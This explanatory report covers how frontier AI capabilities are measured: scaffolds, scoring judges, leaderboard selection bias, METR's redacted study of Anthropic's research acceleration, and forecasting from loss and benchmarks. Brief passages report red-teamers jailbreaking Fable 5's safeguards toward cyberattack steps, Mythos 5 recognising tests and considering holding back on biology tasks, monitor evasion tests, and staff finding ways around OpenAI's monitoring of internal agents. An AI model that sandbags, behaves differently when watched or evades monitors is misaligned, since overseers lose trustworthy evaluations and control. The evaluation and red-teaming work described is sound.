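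**Scaffold and scoring.** In January 2026, METR moved its time-horizon tests from Vivaria, software it had built itself, to Inspect, a framework from the UK's AI Security Institute. It ran five models on the same tasks in both, which gives an unusually clean measurement of how much the surrounding software matters. METR reports these time horizons, in minutes, with its confidence intervals:

| Model | Vivaria | Inspect |
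|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 (4.2–18.1) | 6.0 (2.8–12.4) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (29–94) | 59 (27–114) |
| o3 | 94 (49–171) | 78 (39–150) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 (56–247) | 164 (71–437) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (104–1,285) | 270 (106–1,258) |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest gap in minutes between the two frameworks, with a horizon 34% longer in Inspect than in Vivaria, but this gap may be noise. The intervals overlap almost completely. That doesn't rule out a real difference, because the intervals include uncertainty about the choice of tasks, and both frameworks used the same ones. Comparing each model's results task by task is a more sensitive test. When METR did this, it found no significant difference for Sonnet 4.5, but GPT-4o and o3 both did significantly better in Vivaria. The gap for o3 is therefore probably not noise, even though it is smaller in minutes.

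The size of the framework's effect was uncertain. On METR's newer tasks, o3 had a horizon of 116 minutes in Vivaria and 119 in Inspect, so an evaluator can't apply a standard correction. The choice of tasks can matter more than the framework. When METR changed both, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, and METR attributes changes of this kind mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs.

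Developers have an advantage in choosing a scaffold because they know their own models well, but outsiders can reduce that advantage. After trying out a new model, METR may choose the developer's own scaffold, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. A full evaluation usually takes METR at least one to two weeks, and it doesn't evaluate every important model.

Scores still differ slightly when the scaffold is the same. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench measured OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 81%, while Anthropic got 83% for the same model with the same scaffold and effort setting. Favouritism is unlikely to explain the gap, since Anthropic gave its competitor the higher score. Differences in hardware or luck would be enough to explain it, so a two-point gap between a laboratory's result and an outsider's is no reason for suspicion.

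Marking can matter much more than this. DRACO, a benchmark of research reports, uses a language model as its judge, and changing the judge can move a score by 10 to 25 points, although the ranking of the systems stays the same. Anthropic had to use a different judge because the original was no longer available, and it warns that its scores are not directly comparable with those in the benchmark's paper.

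Outsiders testing a public release can sometimes get around the safeguards that make it refuse requests, and so see some of the capabilities those safeguards block. Within a few hours, the UK's AI Security Institute found a way to get Fable 5 to answer individual questions about cyberattacks. After about two more days, it could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack, but not reliably through a complete one. Such tests help evaluate the safeguards but are a poor measure of the model's ability, because an attack that stalls may have failed for lack of skill or because a classifier blocked it.

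Safeguards also block some harmless work. Anthropic says it prioritized catching dangerous requests over precision to launch sooner. It later updated the biology safeguards to reduce false alarms. A public score can therefore rise while the underlying model stays the same.

At first, Fable 5's safeguard against helping competitors build AI altered the model's abilities while the model was working. By 11 June, two days after the launch, Anthropic had changed the safeguard to switch to a weaker model instead. Tests of Fable on such tasks in the first two days therefore measured a version that is no longer available.

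In April 2025, Meta announced that a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model had scored 1417 on the chatbot voting site LMArena, which put it in second place. This was an "experimental" version that Meta had tuned for conversation. When LMArena added the version that people could download, it ranked 32nd.

LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customized, and LMArena changed its own rules. Meta replied that it experiments with all kinds of variants, and it denied a separate rumour that it had trained on test questions. Its announcement had used the word "experimental", but few readers would have understood from this that they could not get the model with that score.

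In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on LMArena before the launch. Doing this can raise a score even if the variants are equally good. Each score includes some luck in which opponents and voters a model happens to get. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, and their scores differed by 17 points. If luck typically moves a score by 10 points in either direction, the best of 27 identical entries will be about 20 points too high on average:

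*expected best score ≈ true score + (2 × 10)*

Twenty points is a small advantage, equivalent to winning about 53% of votes instead of 50%, but it can be worth several places when the leading models are close together. It can't explain a fall from second to 32nd, which must mostly reflect Meta's special tuning. LMArena objected that any company could test as many variants as it liked, so companies that tested fewer had not been treated unfairly. That answers the charge of favouritism but not the statistical objection, because the best score from many variants is too high even if every company can test that many.

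The same bias can arise inside a laboratory when a company tests twenty checkpoints and publishes the best one's score, and nobody outside can count the tries. Averaging several runs of a model chosen in advance avoids most of this bias, and Anthropic's standard procedure in the June card is to average five attempts. There is no such simple remedy for bias from the choice of benchmarks.

Even after a model has finished training, it can use a search tool to look up the answers to a published test, and any updated version may have trained on them. For Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the questions, had another model check the transcripts for copied answers, and marked confirmed cases as incorrect. An outsider who skipped these steps might get a higher score than the laboratory did.

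New test questions are useful only until models can train on them. The 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad took place in March, after Anthropic had collected almost all of Mythos 5's training data, so the model's near-perfect score is good evidence of its ability. The same score from a model trained a year later would be much weaker evidence.

Mythos 5 can often tell a test from real use, which may lead it to behave differently during evaluations. The helpful-only version also occasionally considered holding back on dangerous biology tasks, though Anthropic thinks this had little effect on its conclusions. Outside evaluators face both problems too, and they usually have fewer ways of detecting them.

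### Maximum capability and what users get

A laboratory's own tests normally give the better estimate of the most a model can do, because the laboratory can switch off refusals, spend more on each question and train the model further. But this advantage depends on effort. Anthropic's first estimate of Mythos 5's ability to evade a monitor was close to zero, and it rose only because someone searched for a better prompt. Millions of users also try things that no laboratory thought of. If one of them gets a well-documented result that beats the laboratory's figure, that figure was too low.

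Independent tests of the shipped product are better evidence of what users get than laboratory tests, as long as the testers use settings that people pay for. A score at maximum effort may be a poor guide for a subscriber who wants an answer in thirty seconds. Even a good public test goes out of date when the company changes a safeguard or a default setting.

When only the laboratory's score is available, the amount to lower it when estimating the public product's performance depends on the subject. The June results suggest lowering it almost not at all for ordinary programming at the same effort setting. For attacks on software, the weaker fallback model's score is a better estimate than anything Anthropic published about Mythos 5.

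## What can outside evaluators learn when a laboratory lets them in?

In a high-access assessment, outside evaluators examine a laboratory's internal data and question its staff, under agreed limits on what they may publish. The fullest public example is METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. No test of a released model could answer that question, because the answer depends on models only employees have used and on how those employees work.

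METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason. Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees on the project from 12 August to 29 October. It held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and employees' use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

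*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a longer list from METR. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The list includes measures from pretraining and reinforcement learning, the computing power used in each area of training, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI helped, and forecasts for a future model.

METR also saw benchmark scores for models that Anthropic had not released, and the date each model became available to most employees. With those dates, METR could put a model that was never released on the same timeline as the public ones. But METR didn't test the unreleased models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR worked from records and interviews, and neither requested nor received access to those models. Anthropic could also decline individual requests for data, although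 METR got more than it had expected.

The scores for unreleased models are therefore still Anthropic's measurements. METR could ask the researchers what a number meant, but it could not look for a better prompt or rerun a test. A fault like the one in Anthropic's speed-up test, where the processor varied between runs, would be hard to spot in a table of results.

### How much faster?

The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny gives METR's estimate that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a post by a reader who redrew METR's chart, puts the recent trend at 29 points a year, which implies an earlier trend of about 15 points a year.

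The interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa points out, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. METR also tried different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed. The resulting estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

| Analysis | Recent rate, relative to the earlier one | Progress in one recent year, at the earlier rate |
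|---|---|---|
| Lowest alternative | 1.1 | 13 months |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 | 17 months |
| Main analysis | 1.9 | 23 months |
| Highest alternative | 2.9 | 35 months |

Lewis's objection to the ECI applies here, because an acceleration is a claim about the distances between scores.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. One is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. In that case, 1.4 is probably more accurate. The other is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If competitors' scores on recent tests are inflated, those tests will look easier than they are and Anthropic's gains on them will be underestimated, so 1.9 would be more accurate.

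The published data don't show which explanation is right. METR also cautions that Anthropic may have had an unusually slow period before late 2025, which is a separate reason to suspect that 1.9 is too high.

The unreleased models also help show whether progress sped up or jumped once. Mowshowitz explains that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress took one large step when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models and otherwise kept the same pace. The scores of newer internal models make this much harder to believe, because they continue along the steeper line. Adding them also raised the estimate from about 1.7, which Anthropic had published in an earlier system card, to about 1.9.

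METR based its overall conclusion on more than AECI. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though METR said it would not have been surprised by a rate closer to 1.3 or 3 times the old one. The judgment applies only to well-specified tasks, and METR considers the link to broader real-world capability uncertain.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

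METR guesses that AI causes a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. This is easy to misread as meaning that AI does 80% of the research. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the extra progress is 0.9 of the old rate. Assigning 80% of the extra to AI leaves the following rate without it:

*1 + (0.2 × 0.9) = 1.18*

Anthropic would then be progressing about 1.6 times (1.9/1.18) as fast as it would without AI. With the estimate of 1.4 for all developers, the same calculation gives only 1.3.

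The 80% is a subjective estimate. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the most obvious rival explanation, did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, and it says its judgment about the present is substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff had no consensus either, according to Brinsa. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

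Staff also answered informal emoji polls on Slack. In October, they estimated on average that the best internal model sped up their own work about twelvefold, which METR considered very loose evidence. People are bad at estimating how long a task would have taken without help, and a faster researcher may still spend days waiting for a training run to finish.

These numbers aren't necessarily inconsistent, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in this project or see the unredacted report. Her calculation starts from the idea that capability depends on both better algorithms and more training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms in turn requires both labour and computing power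 for experiments. She assumes that these matter about equally:

*progress in algorithms ∝ √(labour × computing for experiments)*

Labour has to increase ninefold to triple the left side without extra computing, so the range of two to three becomes four to nine. Cotra raises this to about ten because researchers use up the easy ideas sooner when they work faster.

This makes the staff's answer more plausible than it sounds, but the agreement between ten and twelve only weakly confirms it. The calculation assumes METR's doubling, attributes it to AI, and then squares the uncertain part. If the acceleration were only 1.4, similar assumptions would require about three times as much labour at first, and the polls would look far too optimistic.

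METR reported that AI could not yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers saw "signs of life". It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Anthropic redacted details of the bottlenecks METR considered.

### What Anthropic redacted

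Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR was allowed to disclose that information had been redacted and whether a finding depended on it. At the top of the report, METR stated that Anthropic had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did so because the information could accelerate other AI developers.

The redacted material includes important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. According to Cotra, it also includes METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He acknowledged that the redactions made those conclusions harder to check, but defended the redactions as protecting commercially sensitive details.

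The defence is plausible, because an explanation of which research methods were working, and how well, could be very valuable to a competitor. But the company decides what counts as sensitive, and outsiders can't judge whether it removed more than it needed to.

Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. METR does say that the redacted evidence informed its conclusions most, but it adds that much of it had multiple plausible interpretations, so there is little reason to think the redactions hide a decisive result.

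Readers can still check the shape of the AECI trend because METR published a chart of the scores. dprkay used Claude to redraw the chart with public models only, with Opus models only, and with the largest model of each period, and found that METR's data were evidence against a single jump but fit quite well with a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier slope. Under that fit, progress still accelerated, but by less than METR's main estimate.

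The same reader can't check whether the scores are right, because most of the underlying benchmarks are private and nobody outside can run the unreleased models. METR also warns that the models are increasingly close to the maximum on these benchmarks. The reader can check even less about the 80% estimate.

### Two versions of one risk report

METR's access also let it compare Anthropic's public and private writing. Anthropic periodically publishes an assessment of the dangers its models pose. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) covered the period to 15 July, and METR received a private version.

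In the public version, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa quotes the private version, which was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

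METR's criticism is fair. The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but it would also have been consistent with an estimate of 1.2. Readers had no way to know that the company was so close to the threshold or that it thought it might have crossed it.

It is less clear that METR's later estimate proves Anthropic's public statement wrong. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic was comparing its pace with what it would have been without AI, while METR's headline figure compares the present with an earlier period. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as in that period and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI makes progress only about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

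The factor of two matters because of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions the company will take as its models become more capable. According to Cotra, the policy's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible cause. AI therefore doesn't have to account for the whole doubling.

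METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Early in November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it might be about to meet its threshold. On 10 November, it said in an amended securities filing that it had met it, citing its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress rather than observations of current models. METR's report came out between the two statements, but the timing doesn't show that the report caused the change.

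Access can also help outside evaluators find flaws in a laboratory's evidence. In an earlier review, in May, METR (2026) examined the equivalent section of Anthropic's February report, which relied partly on a survey of employees. METR found that the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to support much of a conclusion, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

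METR still agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but mainly because of its own tests and the lack of public reports of the model automating any important field. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence.

### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic also publishes some internal measurements without an outside evaluator. Its *When AI builds itself* used public benchmarks and previously unreported company data to argue that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's work. In September 2026, another Anthropic post, on measuring the pace of AI development, estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

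This estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. They can assess far more work than people could read, but Claude was rating Claude's own contribution. The ratings could be systematically too high or too low. A model might overrate its contribution to a project if the important decisions were made in a conversation it had no access to, or underrate it if a person later tidied up the work. An outside evaluator could estimate the error by having experienced researchers rate a random sample of the same projects without seeing the model's ratings.

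If the rating method stayed the same and its errors stayed about the same size, the rise since February, from under 1% to 26%, is more informative than the level. A small constant bias could not easily explain a rise that large.

The share also doesn't measure how much faster research became. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The true effect could be larger, because AI also helps with the projects that people lead, or smaller, because people spend time supervising and correcting Claude. METR therefore had to look at other evidence.

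Even much better data might not settle how far AI research has been automated. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says existing evidence is insufficient to measure this automation and recommends better access to indicators. It also warns that experts may interpret the same new data differently because they hold different assumptions about how research works.

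### Government testing and the law

The British and American governments' AI institutes have also tested models before release, under voluntary agreements. In November 2024, for example, they published joint tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, covering its safeguards and its abilities in biology, cyberattacks and software development. Such tests let officials run a model themselves, whereas METR did not run Anthropic's unreleased models in its acceleration study. But a test shortly before release usually comes after the laboratory has begun using the model, and a model the company never intends to sell may not get such a test.

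Anthropic's August report disclosed one such model. The company calls it Model 2 and has no plans to release it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

California sets the clearest duties for models used only internally. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework that covers catastrophic risks from internal use. They must also send summaries of their risk assessments for such use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from public-records requests. Developers may redact trade secrets from published documents, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the full versions for five years. The act does not require them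 to give outside evaluators access.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing on amendments that bring it close to California's law. It takes effect in January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, whereas California normally allows 15 days. The European Union's AI Act mainly regulates general-purpose models that companies place on the European market, so it may not cover a model that stays inside a laboratory. If a model does reach the market, the developer's duties include assessing risks from its development.

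These laws mostly require a company to assess itself and tell an official what it found. None of them gives the public the sort of data that METR saw.

### What evaluators still depend on

High access is most useful for questions about the company, such as whether an internal model exists, when staff began using it, or whether a public statement matches a private one. Evaluators can also attack internal systems directly. METR describes a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, looked for ways around OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. They found several new vulnerabilities that an outsider could not have found by testing ChatGPT. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones affecting systems in use, but Bot Mutiny notes that METR has not verified this.

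The terms of access vary a good deal, even between METR's recent projects at Anthropic:

| Project | What METR could see | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the August report's section on misalignment, October 2026 | The private report | Could veto or redact the review, but did neither |
| Acceleration study, November 2026 | Internal data, the private report and staff | Could redact, and removed much of the important evidence |
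| Team with employee-like access, announced in October 2026 | Internal tools and workspace | No veto, but can require some redactions |

The first project was relatively light. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the document that Anthropic gave the reviewers. They made minor changes after feedback from the company but did not change their conclusions. A review with no redactions can therefore rest on much less evidence than a heavily redacted one.

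Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the third arrangement. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can't block their conclusions. This is better than giving Anthropic a veto, but readers must still take a conclusion largely on trust if they can't see the evidence for it.

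Access can also change during a project. Midway through the acceleration study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. Bot Mutiny also reports METR's disclosure that one team member had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

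The last problem is the hardest to remove. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. METR also refuses payment for such work, and in August it announced that funders had committed about $71 million. But it still needs a laboratory's permission to see inside, which gives it an incentive to stay welcome, although its published criticism is good evidence that it hasn't simply given in.

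Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that access matters, but so do evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests. Anthropic could let a second organisation analyse the same unredacted data without consulting METR first. If both reached similar estimates, readers would depend less on METR's judgment. Readers would still depend on Anthropic to give both teams the relevant records, including any that made its progress or public statements look worse.

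## Can a system be assessed without being tested?

Sometimes nobody has run the relevant test on a system. The model may still be in training, its developer may not be giving outsiders access, or the test may take weeks. Until someone runs the test, assessors can only predict the result from the model's training, its scores on other tests, or how earlier models performed. These methods have worked fairly well for skills that earlier models already had, but they are close to useless for showing what a new model can't do.

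### Prediction from training

A language model's first stage of training is pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token in an enormous quantity of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly it does this. The evaluator takes some text that was not in the training data, looks up the probability *p* that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and calculates:

*loss = average of −ln(p)*

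If the model gives the right token a probability of 90%, the loss on that token is 0.11. At 50% it is 0.69, and at 1% it is 4.6. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 0.69 is a perplexity of 2, which is equivalent, on average, to the uncertainty of a choice between two equally likely tokens.

Loss is useful for prediction because it follows scaling laws, formulas that relate it to the size of the model and the data and computing power that go into training. A simple one is:

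*L = E + A × C^(−b)*

*C* is the amount of computing, and *E* is the loss that would remain even with unlimited computing, because text is partly unpredictable. Developers estimate the constants from small models. Suppose three trial runs, each with ten times the computing of the one before, reach losses of 2.70, 2.40 and 2.19. The second improvement is 70% of the first, so before paying for the large run, the developer can predict that another tenfold increase would reduce the loss by about 0.15, to 2.04.

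Such forecasts can be good enough to publish in advance. In *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026), the Marin team predicted a loss of 2.252 before training a model with 129 billion parameters. The finished model's loss was lower than predicted. This is better evidence than a curve fitted afterwards, because the team could not adjust its prediction to the result.

Predicting whether the model can do a particular task is harder. Part of the reason is arithmetic. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and one mistake ruins it. If the model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently, it completes the task with probability *p*^50:

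| Chance of getting each step right | Loss per step | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.105 | 0.5% |
| 95% | 0.051 | 8% |
| 99% | 0.010 | 61% |

The loss falls steadily, by about 0.05 and then 0.04, but someone who looked only at performance on the task would think the ability had appeared with almost no warning.

A jump of this kind may still be predictable. In the example, the logarithm of the success rate is −50 times the loss, so if one follows a smooth curve, the other does too. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in real models. The logarithm of accuracy on several popular benchmarks followed a simple power law in the training budget, provided the ratio of training tokens to parameters stayed fixed.

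The harder problem is that loss is an average over all sorts of text. A model can lower it by getting better at chemistry or at legal boilerplate, and the average doesn't show which. *Forecasting How Good a Language Model Will Be* (Patel, 2026) therefore describes loss as easy to extrapolate but a weak guide to performance on tasks. Krajewski and colleagues' approach avoids this problem only for tasks that have a benchmark, and only if the smaller models do well enough on it for a curve to be fitted to their scores.

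### A proposed limit on loss

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using loss as a common industry-wide measure. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most AI techniques only harness the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor. He suggested that developers agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only after reaching a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

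Pachocki also published OpenAI's own figures, which laboratories rarely do. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's code. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68.

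OpenAI noticed the link between 0.76 and mathematics afterwards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. This is a serious weakness when assessing an untested system. At OpenAI's 2026 rate of improvement, getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months, but that calculation doesn't show what the resulting model could do.

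Loss also doesn't measure the effects of anything that happens after pretraining. Mowshowitz points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Over the same period, the time horizon of OpenAI's models rose from about 4 minutes to almost 6 hours. Nearly all of that increase came from later training, especially the reinforcement learning that produced reasoning models.

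Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, focused on this in his reply on 4 December. Kaplan, who helped establish scaling laws in 2020, still calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. He also published Anthropic's curve, though only its slope can be compared with OpenAI's because each company measures loss with its own code. But he sees three drawbacks to using loss as a limit, and *Anthropic の研究* (2026), from the Japanese news site oaoage, summarises them. The drawbacks are that loss ignores gains from reinforcement learning, that companies can shift it by changing how they train the model or format the evaluation, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

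His examples use AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Almost the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Almost the same for all three Sonnets | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Almost the same for all three Sonnets | 140 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
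| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o at practically the same loss. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but scored 12 points below o3, so a limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let the more capable model through. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's conclusion that a model's loss usually indicates the least it can do, but not the most. Even that minimum assumes that the developer does a reasonable job of the later training. A raw pretrained model may respond to a question by writing five more questions.

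In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much of the improvement in models' capability is not reflected in their loss. He measured the loss of the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models and fitted a formula that predicts a model's ECI from that loss and its release date. At the same loss, a model released a year later scored 6.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models were improving by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of that rate would have continued without any progress in pretraining.

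Loss is therefore a much better predictor when combined with a date. The formula explained 90% of the variation in ECI across the same 19 models used to fit it, but Ivanov is unsure whether the result carries over to closed models. He got nearly the same trend whether he measured loss on code, web text or miscellaneous data. This partly answers the objection that OpenAI's curve mostly reflects a growing emphasis on code in training.

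A company that has agreed to a limit on pre-training perplexity has a reason to make its model's loss look worse than it is. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a model that gives zero probability to every token containing the letter Z. Its loss would be infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. They think auditors would spot this trick but might struggle with subtler ones. They still support the proposal as one part of a larger scheme. A high loss is therefore poor evidence that an unfamiliar system is weak.

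Outsiders usually have no loss figures, so they have to estimate how much compute was used to train a model. Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train, and that public estimates of their training compute were typically too high. Willison (2025) records an earlier correction from Anthropic, which said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars.

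An outsider who overestimates the computing used to train an untested model, and puts that figure into a scaling law, will think the model is stronger than it is. But if the outsider already knows how well the model performs, the same mistake makes Anthropic's methods look less efficient than they are, and the outsider will then underestimate what the company could do with a very large training run.

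### Prediction from other tests

Observational scaling laws avoid the problem by replacing the amount of computing with scores on other tests. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) introduced them. As *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* explains, the method starts with 77 models' scores on seven benchmarks and boils them down to a few capability numbers for each model. It then predicts the score on a new task with an S-shaped curve:

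*expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(α + β₁s₁ + β₂s₂ + ...)))*

The *s* values are the model's capabilities, each *β* is how much that capability matters for the task, and *α* is how easy the task is. The formula is much like the ECI formula, but with several capabilities instead of one. Companies differ in how much capability they get from the same amount of computing, so an ordinary scaling law needs a separate fit for each family of models. Here all the families share one scale, so the researchers have far more data to fit.

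To check the method, the researchers fitted the curves to the weaker models only and then used them to predict how the stronger ones would perform. These predictions were more accurate than predictions based on computing power or the number of parameters. The researchers also registered some forecasts in advance and later added results for models released after the paper.

The same idea works for time horizons, which METR is slow to measure. In February 2026, a forum author tried to predict the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex before METR measured them. He extended the ECI with four benchmarks for which the newest models had scores. He then fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon for eight models that METR had already measured, and used it to predict the time horizon of each new model.

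The estimate for Codex was close to the 8.7 hours that his Twitter followers had guessed. The estimate for Opus was far above their guess of 7.9 hours, largely because of its very high score on ARC-AGI-2, the hardest benchmark in the set. He didn't believe the Opus estimate, and suspected that both companies had published the results that made them look good. He settled on 8.7 hours for Opus and 8.25 for Codex.

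Shortly afterwards, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had an even higher score on ARC-AGI-2. When he added it and ran the calculation again, ARC-AGI-2 looked easier and SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark, looked harder. Opus therefore got less credit for its best result, and Codex moved slightly ahead, although there was no new information about either model.

METR then measured about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 and 5.8 hours for Codex. The updated calculation had put them in the wrong order. The first calculation, which the author had distrusted, had correctly put Opus well ahead, but this may have been luck because its result depended heavily on a single benchmark.

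It is also hard to say how far off his 8.7 hours was, because the measurement it was meant to predict is itself uncertain. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) shows that Opus 4.6's horizon drops from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes when the roughly 15% of tasks that are public are excluded. Anthropic said it had not trained on them, and METR suspects the drop mainly shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the result. Changing Opus's few failures on very short tasks to successes also lowers its horizon, to 9 hours, because the fitted curve becomes steeper.

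In *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, Donahue (2026) used a similar method to estimate Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon before METR had published a result. A line fitted to 14 recent models gave about 16 hours. According to The Decoder, METR later estimated at least 16 hours, with a confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The forecast was consistent with this, but METR's figure was at the upper end of what its tasks could measure, so the true horizon could have been much longer.

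Donahue also reports that the forecast depended on the choice of curve. With 19 models, a straight line gave 15.9 hours, a quadratic 27.1 and a cubic 7.7. The cubic fitted the existing data best, but it predicted that Mythos Preview would do worse than Opus 4.6, which is hard to believe because Mythos Preview scored higher on the benchmarks. A close fit to older models is little help in choosing between curves here, because Mythos Preview was beyond the range of the data. On Donahue's main line, each point of the capability score changes the time horizon by about 6%, so a five-point error in the score changes the forecast by about a third.

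### Prediction from predecessors

A simpler method is to take the developer's previous model and assume that progress continues at the usual rate. With METR's January 2026 doubling time of 131 days, this gives:

*predicted horizon = previous model's horizon × 2^(days since its release / 131)*

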